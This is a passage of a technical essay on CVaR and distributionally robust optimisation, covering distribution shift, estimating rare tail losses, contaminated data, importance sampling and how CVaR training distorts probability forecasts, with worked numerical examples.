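Some shifts happen gradually while the system is running, so engineers can respond. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, study a learner that updates its decision at every step while the losses drift. They show that CVaR changes by at most $1/\alpha$ times the average absolute change in loss. Suppose a sixth case in model B's hundred becomes hard. The average loss changes by 7.5/100 = 0.075, while B's CVaR at 10% rises ten times as much, from 4.25 to 5.0, so CVaR can change quickly even when the mean barely changes.

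Wang and colleagues give a different kind of guarantee from those above. It compares the learner's total CVaR over $T$ steps with the total from making the best decision at every step. The average gap per step shrinks towards zero if the total drift grows more slowly than $T$. A hospital whose patients change slowly over ten years might meet this condition, if it keeps collecting outcomes and updating the model. But because the guarantee concerns the average, the model can still perform badly for a month, and a sudden change can cause harm before the learner adapts.

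A system can also cause a shift by acting differently. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy known to be safe, such as the current version of a model that answers medical questions, and a new policy that may be better. Nobody knows in advance how often the new policy will make false claims. But the developers know how likely each policy is to give any particular answer, so they can calculate how many times more likely the new policy is to give it. Prinster and colleagues limit this ratio, and use data from the safe policy to decide how high the limit can be without exceeding the user's tolerance for harm.

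This is the same kind of cap as in the CVaR theorem, except that the developers enforce it. If the safe policy gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and no answer becomes more than five times as likely, the new policy gives a harmful answer at most 5% of the time. The argument holds only if the same questions keep arriving and the same answers keep having the same effects, so Prinster and colleagues assume a stationary environment.

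The assumption that the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is fixed fails when people respond to the system. Once applicants learn what a loan model rewards, they may change their applications, and the population then depends on which model the lender chose. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) lets the uncertainty set vary with the decision, here the choice of model $h$, replacing $\mathcal{U}$ with $\mathcal{U}(h)$. This can represent the problem, but someone still has to predict how much people will change their behaviour in response to each model.

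The table pairs each kind of shift with a set. (Which of these shifts occur most in practice is a separate question, as is how large to make the set.)

| What changes | What must stay fixed | Uncertainty set | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of unidentified groups, by at most 1/α | The possible cases and their losses | Capped reweightings (CVaR) | More loan applicants from a group the lender cannot record |
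| The overall mix, within a budget | The possible cases and their losses | Divergence ball | A speech recogniser's users have a different mix of accents |
| Shares of known groups | The distribution within each group | Mixtures of groups (group DRO) | Doctors order different combinations of tests |
| Shares of outcomes | What the inputs look like for each outcome | Mixtures of outcome classes | Flu season |
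| Inputs | The distribution of outcomes for each input | Capped reweightings of inputs | Photographs from other countries |
| One kind of decision | The population, and what follows from each decision | Capped reweightings of one conditional distribution | A new hospital rarely orders a test |
| Inputs, by small amounts | A limit on the total movement | Wasserstein ball | A new camera takes brighter pictures |
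| Losses, gradually | A limit on the total drift | None fixed in advance; the learner keeps updating | A hospital's patients change over ten years |
| The system's own behaviour | How the world responds to each action | Policies with a capped likelihood ratio | A new version of a medical chatbot |

### What no reweighting covers

Reweighting changes how often each case occurs but not the loss assigned to it. If the scoring scale understates a harm, as the scale that stopped at 1 did for model B's disasters, the theorem bounds only the recorded loss, not the injuries.

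A tail-risk objective partly covers changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain mark on a scan have a tumour. Reweighting inputs and outcomes together, with each weight capped at ten, can raise this rate to 50% without changing how common such scans are, or to 100% if they become half as common. But if no patients with that mark had a tumour, reweighting would leave the rate at zero. If the set of shifts allows only the inputs to change, the original 5% rate cannot change at all.

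A hazard that never appears in the data has a frequency of zero, and reweighting the data cannot change that. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency department data to estimate how a model will perform in an intensive care unit. Some events in intensive care cannot happen in an emergency department, so no choice of $\alpha$ will cover them. A Wasserstein ball can include new cases, but only those close to the observed ones under the chosen transport cost.

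A hazard that exists in the population may be missing from the sample. For example, 36% of samples of twenty contain none of model B's failures. For such a sample, the theorem covers only reweightings of the twenty recorded cases, all of them harmless. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, make the related objection that CVaR protects against a set of distributions near the estimated one, but not if the estimate is so far off that the true distribution lies outside that set.

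Their remedy is a credal set, a set of plausible distributions over outcomes, which grows where evidence is scarce. For each new input, the set includes every distribution that makes the similar training examples at least, say, 5% as likely as the best-fitting distribution does. After 20 similar examples with no failure, a failure rate of $u$ makes the data $(1-u)^{20}$ times as likely as a rate of zero does, so every rate up to about 14% remains plausible. The model then makes the prediction that limits large losses under the worst distribution in the set. It can therefore account for a failure that nobody has observed, provided that someone listed it among the possible outcomes.

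## How much data can say about rare harms

With 10,000 cases and a tail fraction $\alpha$ of 1%, CVaR averages only about 100 cases, or about $\alpha n$ of $n$ cases in general. This effective tail sample size largely determines how accurately CVaR can be estimated. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, considers losses between 0 and some maximum $B$. The error in the estimated CVaR can then be of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, compared with $B/\sqrt{n}$ for the mean, and no estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor. In the example above, the errors are roughly 0.1$B$ for CVaR and 0.01$B$ for the mean, so an engineer may need 100 times as many cases to estimate CVaR as precisely as the mean.

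Changing a single case can also move the estimated CVaR by as much as $B/(\alpha n)$, here a hundredth of $B$, but the mean by only a ten-thousandth of $B$. This matters for privacy because hiding a person's record takes more added noise when the record has more influence, and the people in the tail are often unusual or belong to minorities.

Caccioli and colleagues calculated that, for a portfolio of 100 stocks, an investor would need about 14 years of observations to estimate the best portfolio's CVaR at $\alpha$ = 2.5% to within 10% (cited in Deo and Murthy, 2023, *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*).

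Estimating CVaR takes less data when losses are smooth and extreme values are scarce. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on investment systems, gives a standard error for CVaR at $\alpha$ = 5% that is 2.47 times that of the mean in such a case. Matching the mean's precision then takes about six times as much data, rather than 20 times, because cases outside the tail help to locate where it begins.

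Rare disasters are the opposite case. Suppose one case in 10,000 has a loss of 1,000 and all others have none, so the CVaR at $\alpha$ = 1% is 10. A sample of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, which gives an estimate of 0, and a 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives 10. Otherwise the estimate is 20 or more. The tail still has 100 cases in it, but at least 99 of them usually carry no information about the disaster's size. (An agent that never saw a crash in training has the same problem.)

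Estimates of CVaR also tend to be too low, as Lee, Park and Shin (2020) point out in *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, whereas the sample mean is unbiased. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula picks the threshold $t$ that gives the lowest value on the sample, so the estimate can't be higher than the sample value at the true best threshold. Model B's CVaR at $\alpha$ = 5% is 8. With twenty cases, the estimate is the largest loss, which is 8 in 64% of samples and 0.5 in the rest, so it averages 5.3.

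Training makes the problem harder because it compares many models on the same data, and one of them may look good by luck. For a choice among $N$ models, the error in Mansouri's result grows to order $B\sqrt{\log(2N)/(\alpha n)}$, which is about 0.28$B$ with 1,000 candidates and 100 tail cases. Lee and colleagues prove a bound that also covers infinite classes of models, but it multiplies a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ by $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha$ = 1% and $n$ = 10,000, their bound is larger than $B$ and so provides no guarantee.

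### Losses without a ceiling

These results assume a maximum loss. Mulumudi, Manupriya and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, drop that assumption and require only that, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and some number $M$, every candidate model satisfies

$$E\big[L^{1+\lambda}\big] \le M$$

At $\lambda$ = 1, this means the variance is finite. A smaller $\lambda$ permits heavier tails, in which huge losses are less rare. Suppose losses follow a power law, so that losses ten times as large are always rarer by the same factor. The variance is finite if that factor is more than 100, whereas $\lambda$ = 0.5 only requires it to be more than about 32.

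Let $\hat h$ be the model with the lowest CVaR on the sample and $h^*$ the one with the lowest true CVaR, out of $N$ candidates. Mulumudi and colleagues' bound, which they state with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat h) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h^*) \;\le\; \frac{4}{\alpha}\, M^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}} \left(\frac{\log(4N/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}$$

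The exponent comes from a trade-off between two errors that arise when we cap every loss at $c$ before averaging. The cap lowers the mean by at most $M/(\lambda c^\lambda)$, and the random error in the capped average is about $\sqrt{M c^{1-\lambda}/n}$. Raising the cap reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance when $c$ is about $(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$, which makes both of order $M^{1/(1+\lambda)}\, n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ at $\lambda = 1$ and slows to $n^{-1/3}$ at $\lambda = 0.5$.

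Because of the factor $1/\alpha$, the bound grows faster as $\alpha$ shrinks than the effective tail sample size would suggest, but CVaR can also grow, up to $(M/\alpha)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$. Relative to that maximum, the error is of order $(\alpha n)^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$, so it again depends on the number of tail cases, $\alpha n$. The last column of the table gives this ratio, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

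| λ | How much rarer losses ten times as large must be | Rate | Data needed to halve the error | Relative error with 100 tail cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 100 times | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much | 10% |
| 0.5 | More than 32 times | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much | 22% |
| 0.25 | More than 18 times | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times as much | 40% |

The bound seems to depend too weakly on $\delta$ for a plain sample CVaR. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $M = 1$, a loss of $(10n)^{2/3}$ could have probability $0.1/n$ while every other loss is zero. Nearly 10% of samples would contain the large loss and so overestimate the CVaR by more than the single-model version of the bound at $\delta = 0.05$, which should be exceeded in at most 5% of samples. This doesn't affect the exponent. Mulumudi and colleagues also analyse training on losses capped at $(Mn)^{1/(1+\lambda)}$, which avoids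 this problem and has the same exponent.

They also prove a matching lower bound. For any learning method, some distribution that satisfies the moment condition makes the expected shortfall at least a constant times

$$\frac{M^{1/(1+\lambda)}}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\log N}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}$$

The proof constructs $N$ distributions and $N$ models, with a different best model for each distribution. The distributions differ only in how often certain rare events happen, and $n$ cases contain too few of those events to identify the real distribution. A cleverer algorithm cannot help, so the engineer needs more data or knowledge from elsewhere.

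Data are less informative when each case depends on recent ones, as successive sensor readings do. For dependence that fades exponentially, Mulumudi and colleagues replace $n$ with about $n/\log n$. Ten thousand readings then count as roughly 1,100 independent ones, with about 11 in the worst 1%.

### When one case decides which model wins

At $\alpha$ = 10%, model A's CVaR of 1 is clearly better than model B's. But in a sample of twenty, the tail contains only two cases, so B's estimated CVaR is 0.5 if it never fails and 4.25 if it fails once. B fails exactly once in 38% of such samples, and replacing that case with an ordinary one would switch the choice from A to B. This quickly becomes rare with more data, as the choice depends on a single failure in about 3% of samples of 100 cases and 0.2% of samples of 200.

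With heavy tails the risk can fade much more slowly, as Mulumudi and colleagues show with an example of two models, F and G. Slightly more than a share $1-\alpha$ of cases cost nothing under either model. Every other case has a size $z$ from a distribution whose tail is

$$P(z > y) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{y^{p}(\log y)^2}, \qquad 1 < p < 2$$

so the variance is infinite. F's loss is $z$. G's loss is slightly higher, $z + \gamma$, unless $z$ is between $n$ and $2n$, in which case G's loss is $z + \gamma - Cn$ for a constant $C$ below 1.

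Cases that large are so rare that F has the lower true CVaR, by a margin that does not shrink as $n$ grows. But a sample of $n$ cases sometimes contains exactly one of them. That case gives G an advantage of $Cn$, while F's advantage of $\gamma$ on each high-loss case adds up to at most $\gamma\alpha n$. If $C$ is larger than $\gamma\alpha$, G has the lower CVaR on the sample, but F would have the lower CVaR if that case were replaced with a harmless one.

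The probability of such a sample is at least a constant times $n^{1-p}/(\log n)^2$. For $p$ = 1.5 and $n$ = 10,000, that expression is about 1 in 8,500. As $n$ grows, it falls far more slowly than the exponential rate in the example of A and B.

The example does not support Mulumudi and colleagues' view that average-loss training avoids this weakness of CVaR. More than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of cases have zero loss, so each model's CVaR is its mean loss divided by $\alpha$. Average-loss training would also choose G on the same samples and switch to F when the same case changed. The losses also depend on the dataset size $n$, because the range in which G does well moves outwards as $n$ grows. The theorem therefore does not describe what happens when an engineer collects more data on two fixed models.

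CVaR has one source of instability that the mean lacks, because it depends on a threshold that we have to estimate from the sample. If few losses lie near the threshold, a tiny change in the data can move the estimate a long way. At $\alpha$ = 5%, model B's VaR is 0.5 with five failures in 100 cases and 8 with six. But its CVaR is 8 either way, so a jump in the threshold need not change which model is chosen.

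### Mislabelled cases in the tail

Suppose 1% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 cases are wrong. A good model will disagree with most of these 100 labels and so have a high loss on those cases. They could make up 20% of the tail at $\alpha$ = 5%, and all of it at 1%. An engineer who minimises CVaR would then be training the model to reproduce labelling mistakes. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, blame such outliers for the poor and unstable results of tail-risk training on real data, and their experiments with flipped labels support this.

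Worst-case methods in general have this weakness. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that the worst distribution in an uncertainty set typically moves outlying points further out, which magnifies their influence. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) attributes the conflict between the two approaches to timing. Contamination happens before the engineer chooses a model and is a reason to distrust cases with extreme losses. DRO guards against possible changes after that choice, which are a reason to give those cases more weight.

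Methods for noisy labels therefore do the reverse of CVaR. Lee and colleagues describe one that trains only on the cases with the lowest losses. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reduces the weight of high-loss cases by using the most favourable distribution near the data instead of the least favourable.

Zhai and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases with the highest losses and applies CVaR or a similar objective to the rest. The user has to set $\varepsilon$ at least as high as the true share of outliers. If we apply this to model B with $\varepsilon$ = 5%, we discard all of its failures, and B looks better than A again. We cannot tell from a high loss alone whether a case is a bad label or a real hazard.

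Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, handle corrupted data and distribution shift separately. They first use robust statistics to estimate what the clean data would have shown, then protect against a Wasserstein ball of shifts around the clean distribution. They avoid CVaR-type sets because these may amplify outliers. If an adversary has replaced a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data, the error in their estimate of the worst-case loss is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% roughly halves it. The guarantee applies to models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, not to neural networks, and it assumes convex losses of limited slope and inputs of limited variance.

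### Capping losses and taking medians

Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator for CVaR itself, the truncated median-of-means, for data that are both heavy-tailed and partly corrupt. It works as follows:

1. Shuffle the cases and divide them into blocks of equal size.
2. Choose a candidate model and a threshold $t$, and calculate $t + \max(L_i - t, 0)/\alpha$ for each case. (The average of these values is the quantity in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.)
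3. Replace every value above a cap with the cap.
4. Average the values within each block, and take the median of the block averages.
5. Repeat for other models and thresholds, and choose the pair with the lowest median.

Suppose there are ten blocks of 100 cases. If one record wrongly shows a loss of a million, it affects one block's average and hardly changes the median. If ten records are wrong, only about a third of the blocks are likely to contain none of them, so the median alone offers little protection. The cap then limits the error, since a wrong record can change its block's average by at most a hundredth of the cap. The proof assumes that less than half of the data are corrupt, and that whoever corrupted them did not know how the records would be shuffled.

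The resulting error has two parts. One comes from sampling and shrinks as $n$ grows, at the rate in the table up to a logarithmic factor. The other comes from contamination and is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)}/\alpha$, however large the dataset is.

No estimator can remove the second part. Suppose that $\lambda$ = 0.5, $M$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 1%, and that one record in a thousand shows a loss of 100 while the others show none. The CVaR is 0.001 × 100 / 0.01 = 10 if the large losses are real, and 0 if they are recording errors. Both explanations satisfy the moment condition and produce the same records, so even unlimited data of this kind could not show which is correct. Investigating the individual cases might, and a dataset of 10,000 records would have only about ten of them.

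The estimator has practical limits too. Setting the cap requires some idea of $M$, $\lambda$ and the share of corrupt records. Mulumudi and colleagues search a grid of models, which is feasible only when models have few parameters. Ten parameters with 21 grid values each already give about 17 trillion combinations. In safety work, a real disaster may also have little effect on the median. If a disaster happens once in 10,000 cases, it will probably appear in only one or two of twenty blocks of 500, so the median will barely change. The theory allows for this only through $M$, which someone has to know in advance.

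### Simulating rare events

If engineers have a simulator, they can make dangerous conditions more common than they are in reality and correct for this afterwards. This technique is called importance sampling. Let $f(x)$ be the real probability density of conditions $x$, and $g(x)$ the density used in the simulation. The estimate weights each run by the ratio of the two:

$$t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(L_i - t,\,0)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

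For example, suppose a self-driving car meets a stopped lorry on an icy road once in 10,000 trips. Engineers could simulate this situation in half of their runs and give each such run a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs would then include about 500 encounters, as many as they would expect in five million ordinary runs.

The weights are correct only if the engineers know how often the hazard really occurs. If cars actually meet the lorry once in 2,000 trips, the estimate of that hazard is too low by a factor of five. The simulator also has to reproduce what happens on the ice, and someone has to think to include the lorry in the simulation.

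Deo and Murthy describe two ways to choose the simulation density. The first is to find the dominating points, which are the most likely conditions in each region where the loss exceeds the threshold, and centre the simulation on them. This requires a mathematical description of the region where the system fails and of the distribution of conditions, which must have light tails. A complicated system can have many dominating points, and they move whenever the model changes.

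The second way stretches moderately bad cases into more extreme ones. In Deo and Murthy's illustration, the conditions that cause the worst 1% of losses, once stretched, have much the same pattern as those that cause the worst 0.01%. The engineer does not have to locate the failures in advance, but still needs the density $f$, and the method relies on the worst cases resembling the moderately bad ones.

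When its assumptions hold, either method can greatly reduce the number of simulation runs needed. With ordinary sampling, that number is proportional to $1/\alpha$, while with importance sampling it grows more slowly than any power of $1/\alpha$. The saving applies to choosing a model as well as evaluating one. To choose a model, engineers begin with a small simulation, find the best model on it, redirect the simulation towards that model's failures, and repeat with more runs.

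They can also divide a fixed number of runs more efficiently. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) calculates how uncertainty about each group of simulated events affects the final CVaR, and samples most where this effect varies most. If the standard deviation of the effect is three times as high in one of two groups as in the other, giving that group three quarters of the runs reduces the variance of the estimate by 20% compared with an equal split. If the standard deviations are unknown, a first round of sampling has to estimate them.

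Without a simulator, the remaining option is to extrapolate from less extreme losses. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. The method estimates the shape of the tail at a level with enough data, then extends it to levels where the sample may contain no cases. Under a power law with $P(L > x)$ proportional to $x^{-p}$, moving from $\alpha$ = 1% to 0.01% multiplies the VaR by $100^{1/p}$. This factor is 10 for $p$ = 2 but 21.5 for $p$ = 1.5, so a modest error in $p$ can halve the estimate.

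To allow for error, Deo takes the worst case over distributions near the extrapolated one, but excludes those with heavier tails. Ordinary Wasserstein and $\chi^2$ balls include them, which can inflate the estimate enormously. The method therefore relies on the tail following the same pattern beyond the data. That may be reasonable for fire insurance claims, one of Deo's examples, where large fires differ from small ones mainly in size. The method would not work for model B, whose ordinary losses are all 0.5 and cannot be used to predict a loss of 8.

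## What a worst-case objective gives up

With unlimited data, an engineer would know a model's whole loss distribution, and the estimation problems would disappear. But a model trained to minimise CVaR would still do worse on average than it could, and if it predicts probabilities, they may no longer match how often the predicted events happen.

### The price of caution

Suppose a system must choose between a certain loss of 1 and a gamble that loses 20 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. The gamble's mean loss is 0.2. For any $\alpha$ of at least 1%, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes includes all the bad ones, so the gamble's CVaR is 0.01 × 20/$\alpha$ = 0.2/$\alpha$. This exceeds 1 whenever $\alpha$ is below 20%. A system that minimises CVaR at $\alpha$ = 10% will therefore choose the certain loss, which is five times the gamble's mean loss.

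The reweighting theorem helps us judge whether this is sensible. At $\alpha$ = 20% the bad outcome can become five times as common, or 5% of cases, and the gamble's mean loss is then 1. If the bad outcome could plausibly become more common than that, accepting a loss of 1 to avoid the gamble is reasonable. But if the engineers know that its rate can never exceed 2%, perhaps because the manufacturer tests every batch of the component that fails, the gamble's mean loss is at most 0.4. The system then loses at least 0.6 more per case, on average, to guard against a shift that cannot occur.

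The number of uses also matters. Over 1,000 independent uses, the certain losses add up to 1,000, while the gamble fails about ten times and loses about 200. The chance that it fails more than 50 times, which it would have to do to lose more than 1,000, is below one in $10^{18}$. If the engineer applies CVaR to the total instead of to each use, the worst tenth of possible totals for the gamble averages roughly 320, still well below 1,000. Some of the waste comes from applying CVaR to single cases when people care about the sum.

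There are two exceptions. First, if each loss falls on a different patient, other patients' savings do not compensate a patient who loses 20. Second, copies of the same software may share a flaw. If all 1,000 uses fail together with probability 1%, the total loss is either 20,000 or zero. Its CVaR at 10% is 2,000, twice the total of the certain losses.

### Larger and larger uncertainty sets

A smaller $\alpha$ means a larger set of shifts. The table gives the CVaR of each of two gambles. This is also the largest certain loss that someone minimising CVaR would accept to avoid the gamble.

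| Tail fraction α | 1% chance of losing 20 | 0.01% chance of losing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 20 |

In the last row the two gambles look equally bad, although one fails a hundred times as often. A system with that $\alpha$ would accept a certain loss of 19 to avoid either. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss and the probabilities stop mattering. Löhr and colleagues note that their decision rule then becomes Abraham Wald's minimax rule of 1950, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sometimes that rule can't rank the options at all. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a normally distributed quantity under squared error, where the worst possible loss is infinite for every estimate.

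Other uncertainty sets have the same problem. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a procurement problem in which the uncertain quantity lies between 0 and 1, so a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 contains every possible distribution. The fully protective decision then meets its guarantee regardless of the data. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) found datasets on which no radius worked for logistic regression, a standard classifier, because any ball large enough to contain the true distribution gave a trivial classifier.

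A large set can also leave the ranking of classifiers unchanged. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that divergence balls share a limitation of CVaR. With a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, they rank classifiers by ordinary error rate, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%. For example, a $\chi^2$ ball of radius 4.26 raises a 2% error rate to about 31% and a 5% error rate to 50%. The order stays the same because the adversary can make errors more common, but every error counts equally. In practice engineers train on smoother losses, and Hu and colleagues show that the robust objective then acts like average-loss training with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They attribute the problem partly to the ball allowing too many kinds of shift, and recommend assuming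 some structure for the shift instead.

A common approach is to make the ambiguity set just large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that a smaller radius can be enough, because the guarantee only has to cover the loss of the chosen decision. But the right radius then depends on the task, so engineers can't reuse it for a different decision. The procurement study uses this task-specific approach, enlarging the ball until the worst-case loss is at least as high as the actual loss on a target share of data batches. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) ties the radius to a high quantile of past forecast errors, and adds one penalty to stop it from growing needlessly and another to stop it from collapsing.

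All these methods rely on shifts or errors that have already happened. A common shortcut, choosing the radius with the best cross-validated performance, is worse for protecting against shifts. The 2019 paper found that the resulting classifier may not be robust even to the difference between its training sample and the true distribution.

### Noisy populations

A worst-case objective can also focus on a population merely because its outcomes are hard to predict, as with the patients who had only uninformative tests. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. In one population the outcome is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The designer has to use one estimate for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

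| Estimate | Loss in first population | Loss in second population | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 because that estimate has the lower maximum loss. But 0.25 of the loss in the second population is random noise that no estimate could remove. Choosing 0.6 reduces the loss there by 0.03 and raises it in the first population by 0.21. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret instead. Regret is the excess loss that Konti and colleagues minimise for patient groups. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) develops a related method for groups whose noise levels are unknown in advance.

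Agarwal and Zhang also describe how minimising regret can fail. Suppose model A has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two populations, model B has 0.51 and 0.4, and model C has 0 and 1. Regret is measured against the lowest loss in each population, which is 0 in the first and 0.4 in the second, so the largest regret is 0.5 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.6 for C. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects A, which has a loss 0.01 lower than B's in the first population but 0.5 higher in the second. DRO selects B, which is clearly the safer choice if the losses measure harm.

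### Forecasts that no longer match the facts

Many models output a probability, such as an 80% chance that a patient has a disease. Engineers normally train them with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. A common one is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

Löhr and colleagues prove that this property does not hold under CVaR. Minimising CVaR means minimising the expected excess of the loss over a threshold $t$. If a truthful forecast would have a loss above $t$ for some outcomes and below $t$ for others, some other forecast has a lower expected excess under mild conditions.

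In their example the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, and the threshold $t$ is 0.5. A truthful forecast has a log loss of 0.22 if the likely outcome happens and 1.61 if the unlikely one does. Lowering the forecast for the likely outcome raises the first loss and reduces the second. The objective penalises only loss above $t$, so the forecast can fall to $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%, before the first loss is penalised. At that point the loss for the unlikely outcome is 0.93. This forecast minimises the expected excess over $t$, reducing it from 0.22 to 0.09, but it raises the mean log loss from 0.50 to 0.59.

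The true 80% barely affects this calculation. Löhr and colleagues point out that every true probability above about 61% leads to the same forecast. By symmetry, every true probability below 39% becomes 39%, and only those in between stay the same. A similar distortion occurs without log loss. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, a threshold of 0.25 turns 80/20 into 65/35.

The reweighting theorem explains these numbers. The model gives accurate probabilities for a reweighted population, which may never exist. In a population where everyone has an 80% chance of disease, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to $\alpha$ of about 51%. Reweighting at this $\alpha$ can raise the healthy share from 20% to 39%, so the correct forecast becomes a 61% chance of disease. At $\alpha$ = 40% the healthy share can reach half, so the forecast falls to 50% and stays there for any smaller $\alpha$.

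Löhr and colleagues regard the change as a useful correction for overconfidence, which it may be when a model's probabilities are too extreme. But the "worst" outcomes under log loss are those the forecast rated unlikely, regardless of how much they hurt people. In the example, minimising CVaR lowers the forecast probability of disease for a patient who probably has it.

### What a doctor would do with such a forecast

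When a forecaster is calibrated, 80% of the patients given an 80% chance of having a disease turn out to have it. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, stress that a doctor using only calibrated forecasts does best on average by taking them at face value, whatever the harms and benefits of the decision.

Suppose a treatment is mild enough that a doctor would treat nine healthy people to reach one sick person. The doctor should then treat anyone whose risk is above 10%. If CVaR training raises the forecasts to 39% for 100 patients whose true risk is 1%, the doctor will treat all of them. One benefits and 99 are treated unnecessarily. The harm of those 99 treatments equals the benefit of treating eleven sick people, so it would have been better to treat nobody.

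The doctor might require a risk of at least 70% before recommending a dangerous operation. A patient with a true risk of 99% has a forecast of 61% and doesn't get the operation. The distorted forecasts lead to too much treatment in one case and too little in the other, and neither is a useful form of caution. The doctor can't correct the forecasts, because 61% could mean a true risk of 65% or 99%.

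It seems better to keep the forecast truthful and apply risk aversion to the choice of treatment, using losses that measure harm to the patient. Doctors can then decide how cautious to be for each treatment. But nobody knows the true probabilities, which is why Löhr and colleagues combine CVaR with credal sets.

Verma and colleagues describe the effect on calibration as a trade between the tail and everything else. Their starting point is an identity, which in the notation used here is

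$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = E[L] + (1-\alpha)\,\big(E[L \mid \text{tail}] - E[L \mid \text{rest}]\big)$$

They split each term into a calibration error and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the forecasts separate the sick from the healthy. They conclude that CVaR improves forecasts in the tail at the expense of the others, because errors outside the tail have a minus sign. That reading is a little too strong, because cases outside the tail also count positively in $E[L]$, and the two contributions cancel exactly. CVaR therefore neither rewards bad forecasts outside the tail nor penalises them until they become bad enough to enter it. The split also needs care because whether a case is in the tail depends on its outcome. In the 80/20 example, the tail above the threshold consists only of patients who turned out to be healthy, and calibration among them is little evidence of calibration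 among everyone given the same forecast.

Their simulation shows no trade-off. They generated 5,000 people, 20% of whom had a disease, and trained a logistic regression with each objective. The average calibration error was 6.4% with average-loss training and 3.7% with CVaR. Among diseased people, it fell from 21.1% to 7.5%, and using the model to guide their treatment became less harmful. One plausible reason is that the model was too simple for average-loss training to produce calibrated forecasts, whereas Löhr and colleagues' proof assumes that the model can choose any forecast for each input. The result for diseased people is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in a group where everyone is ill, even a calibrated 80% forecast counts as 20 points too low, so raising the forecasts is enough to improve the score.

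### Mixing the mean and CVaR

The simplest compromise gives CVaR a weight $w$ and the mean the rest:

$$\min_h\; (1-w)\,E[L] + w\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)$$

For the 1% chance of losing 20, the mixture equals the mean loss of 0.2 multiplied by $(1-w) + w/\alpha$, whereas plain CVaR multiplies it by $1/\alpha$. The gamble scores worse than the certain loss of 1 when the multiplier is above 5. This happens when $w$ is above 44% at $\alpha$ = 10%, and above 4% at $\alpha$ = 1%. For this choice, a mixture is equivalent to CVaR with a larger $\alpha$. The designer still has to decide how heavily to weight the hazard relative to its actual frequency, and now has two parameters to set.

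The mixture does help with forecasts. With equal weights, $\alpha$ = 50% and the threshold still at 0.5, a true probability of 99% produces a forecast of 97%, and 95% produces 86%. But every true probability between 61% and 82% still produces a forecast of 61%. Any weight on the mean makes very different risks distinguishable again, but the forecasts still don't match the true probabilities.

### Ignoring the rarest alterations

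Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, look for a middle way between average-loss training and adversarial training. They draw small alterations $\delta$ of each input at random and let the model fail on a fraction $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_h\; E_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathrm{VaR}_{\rho}\big(\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\big)\Big]$$

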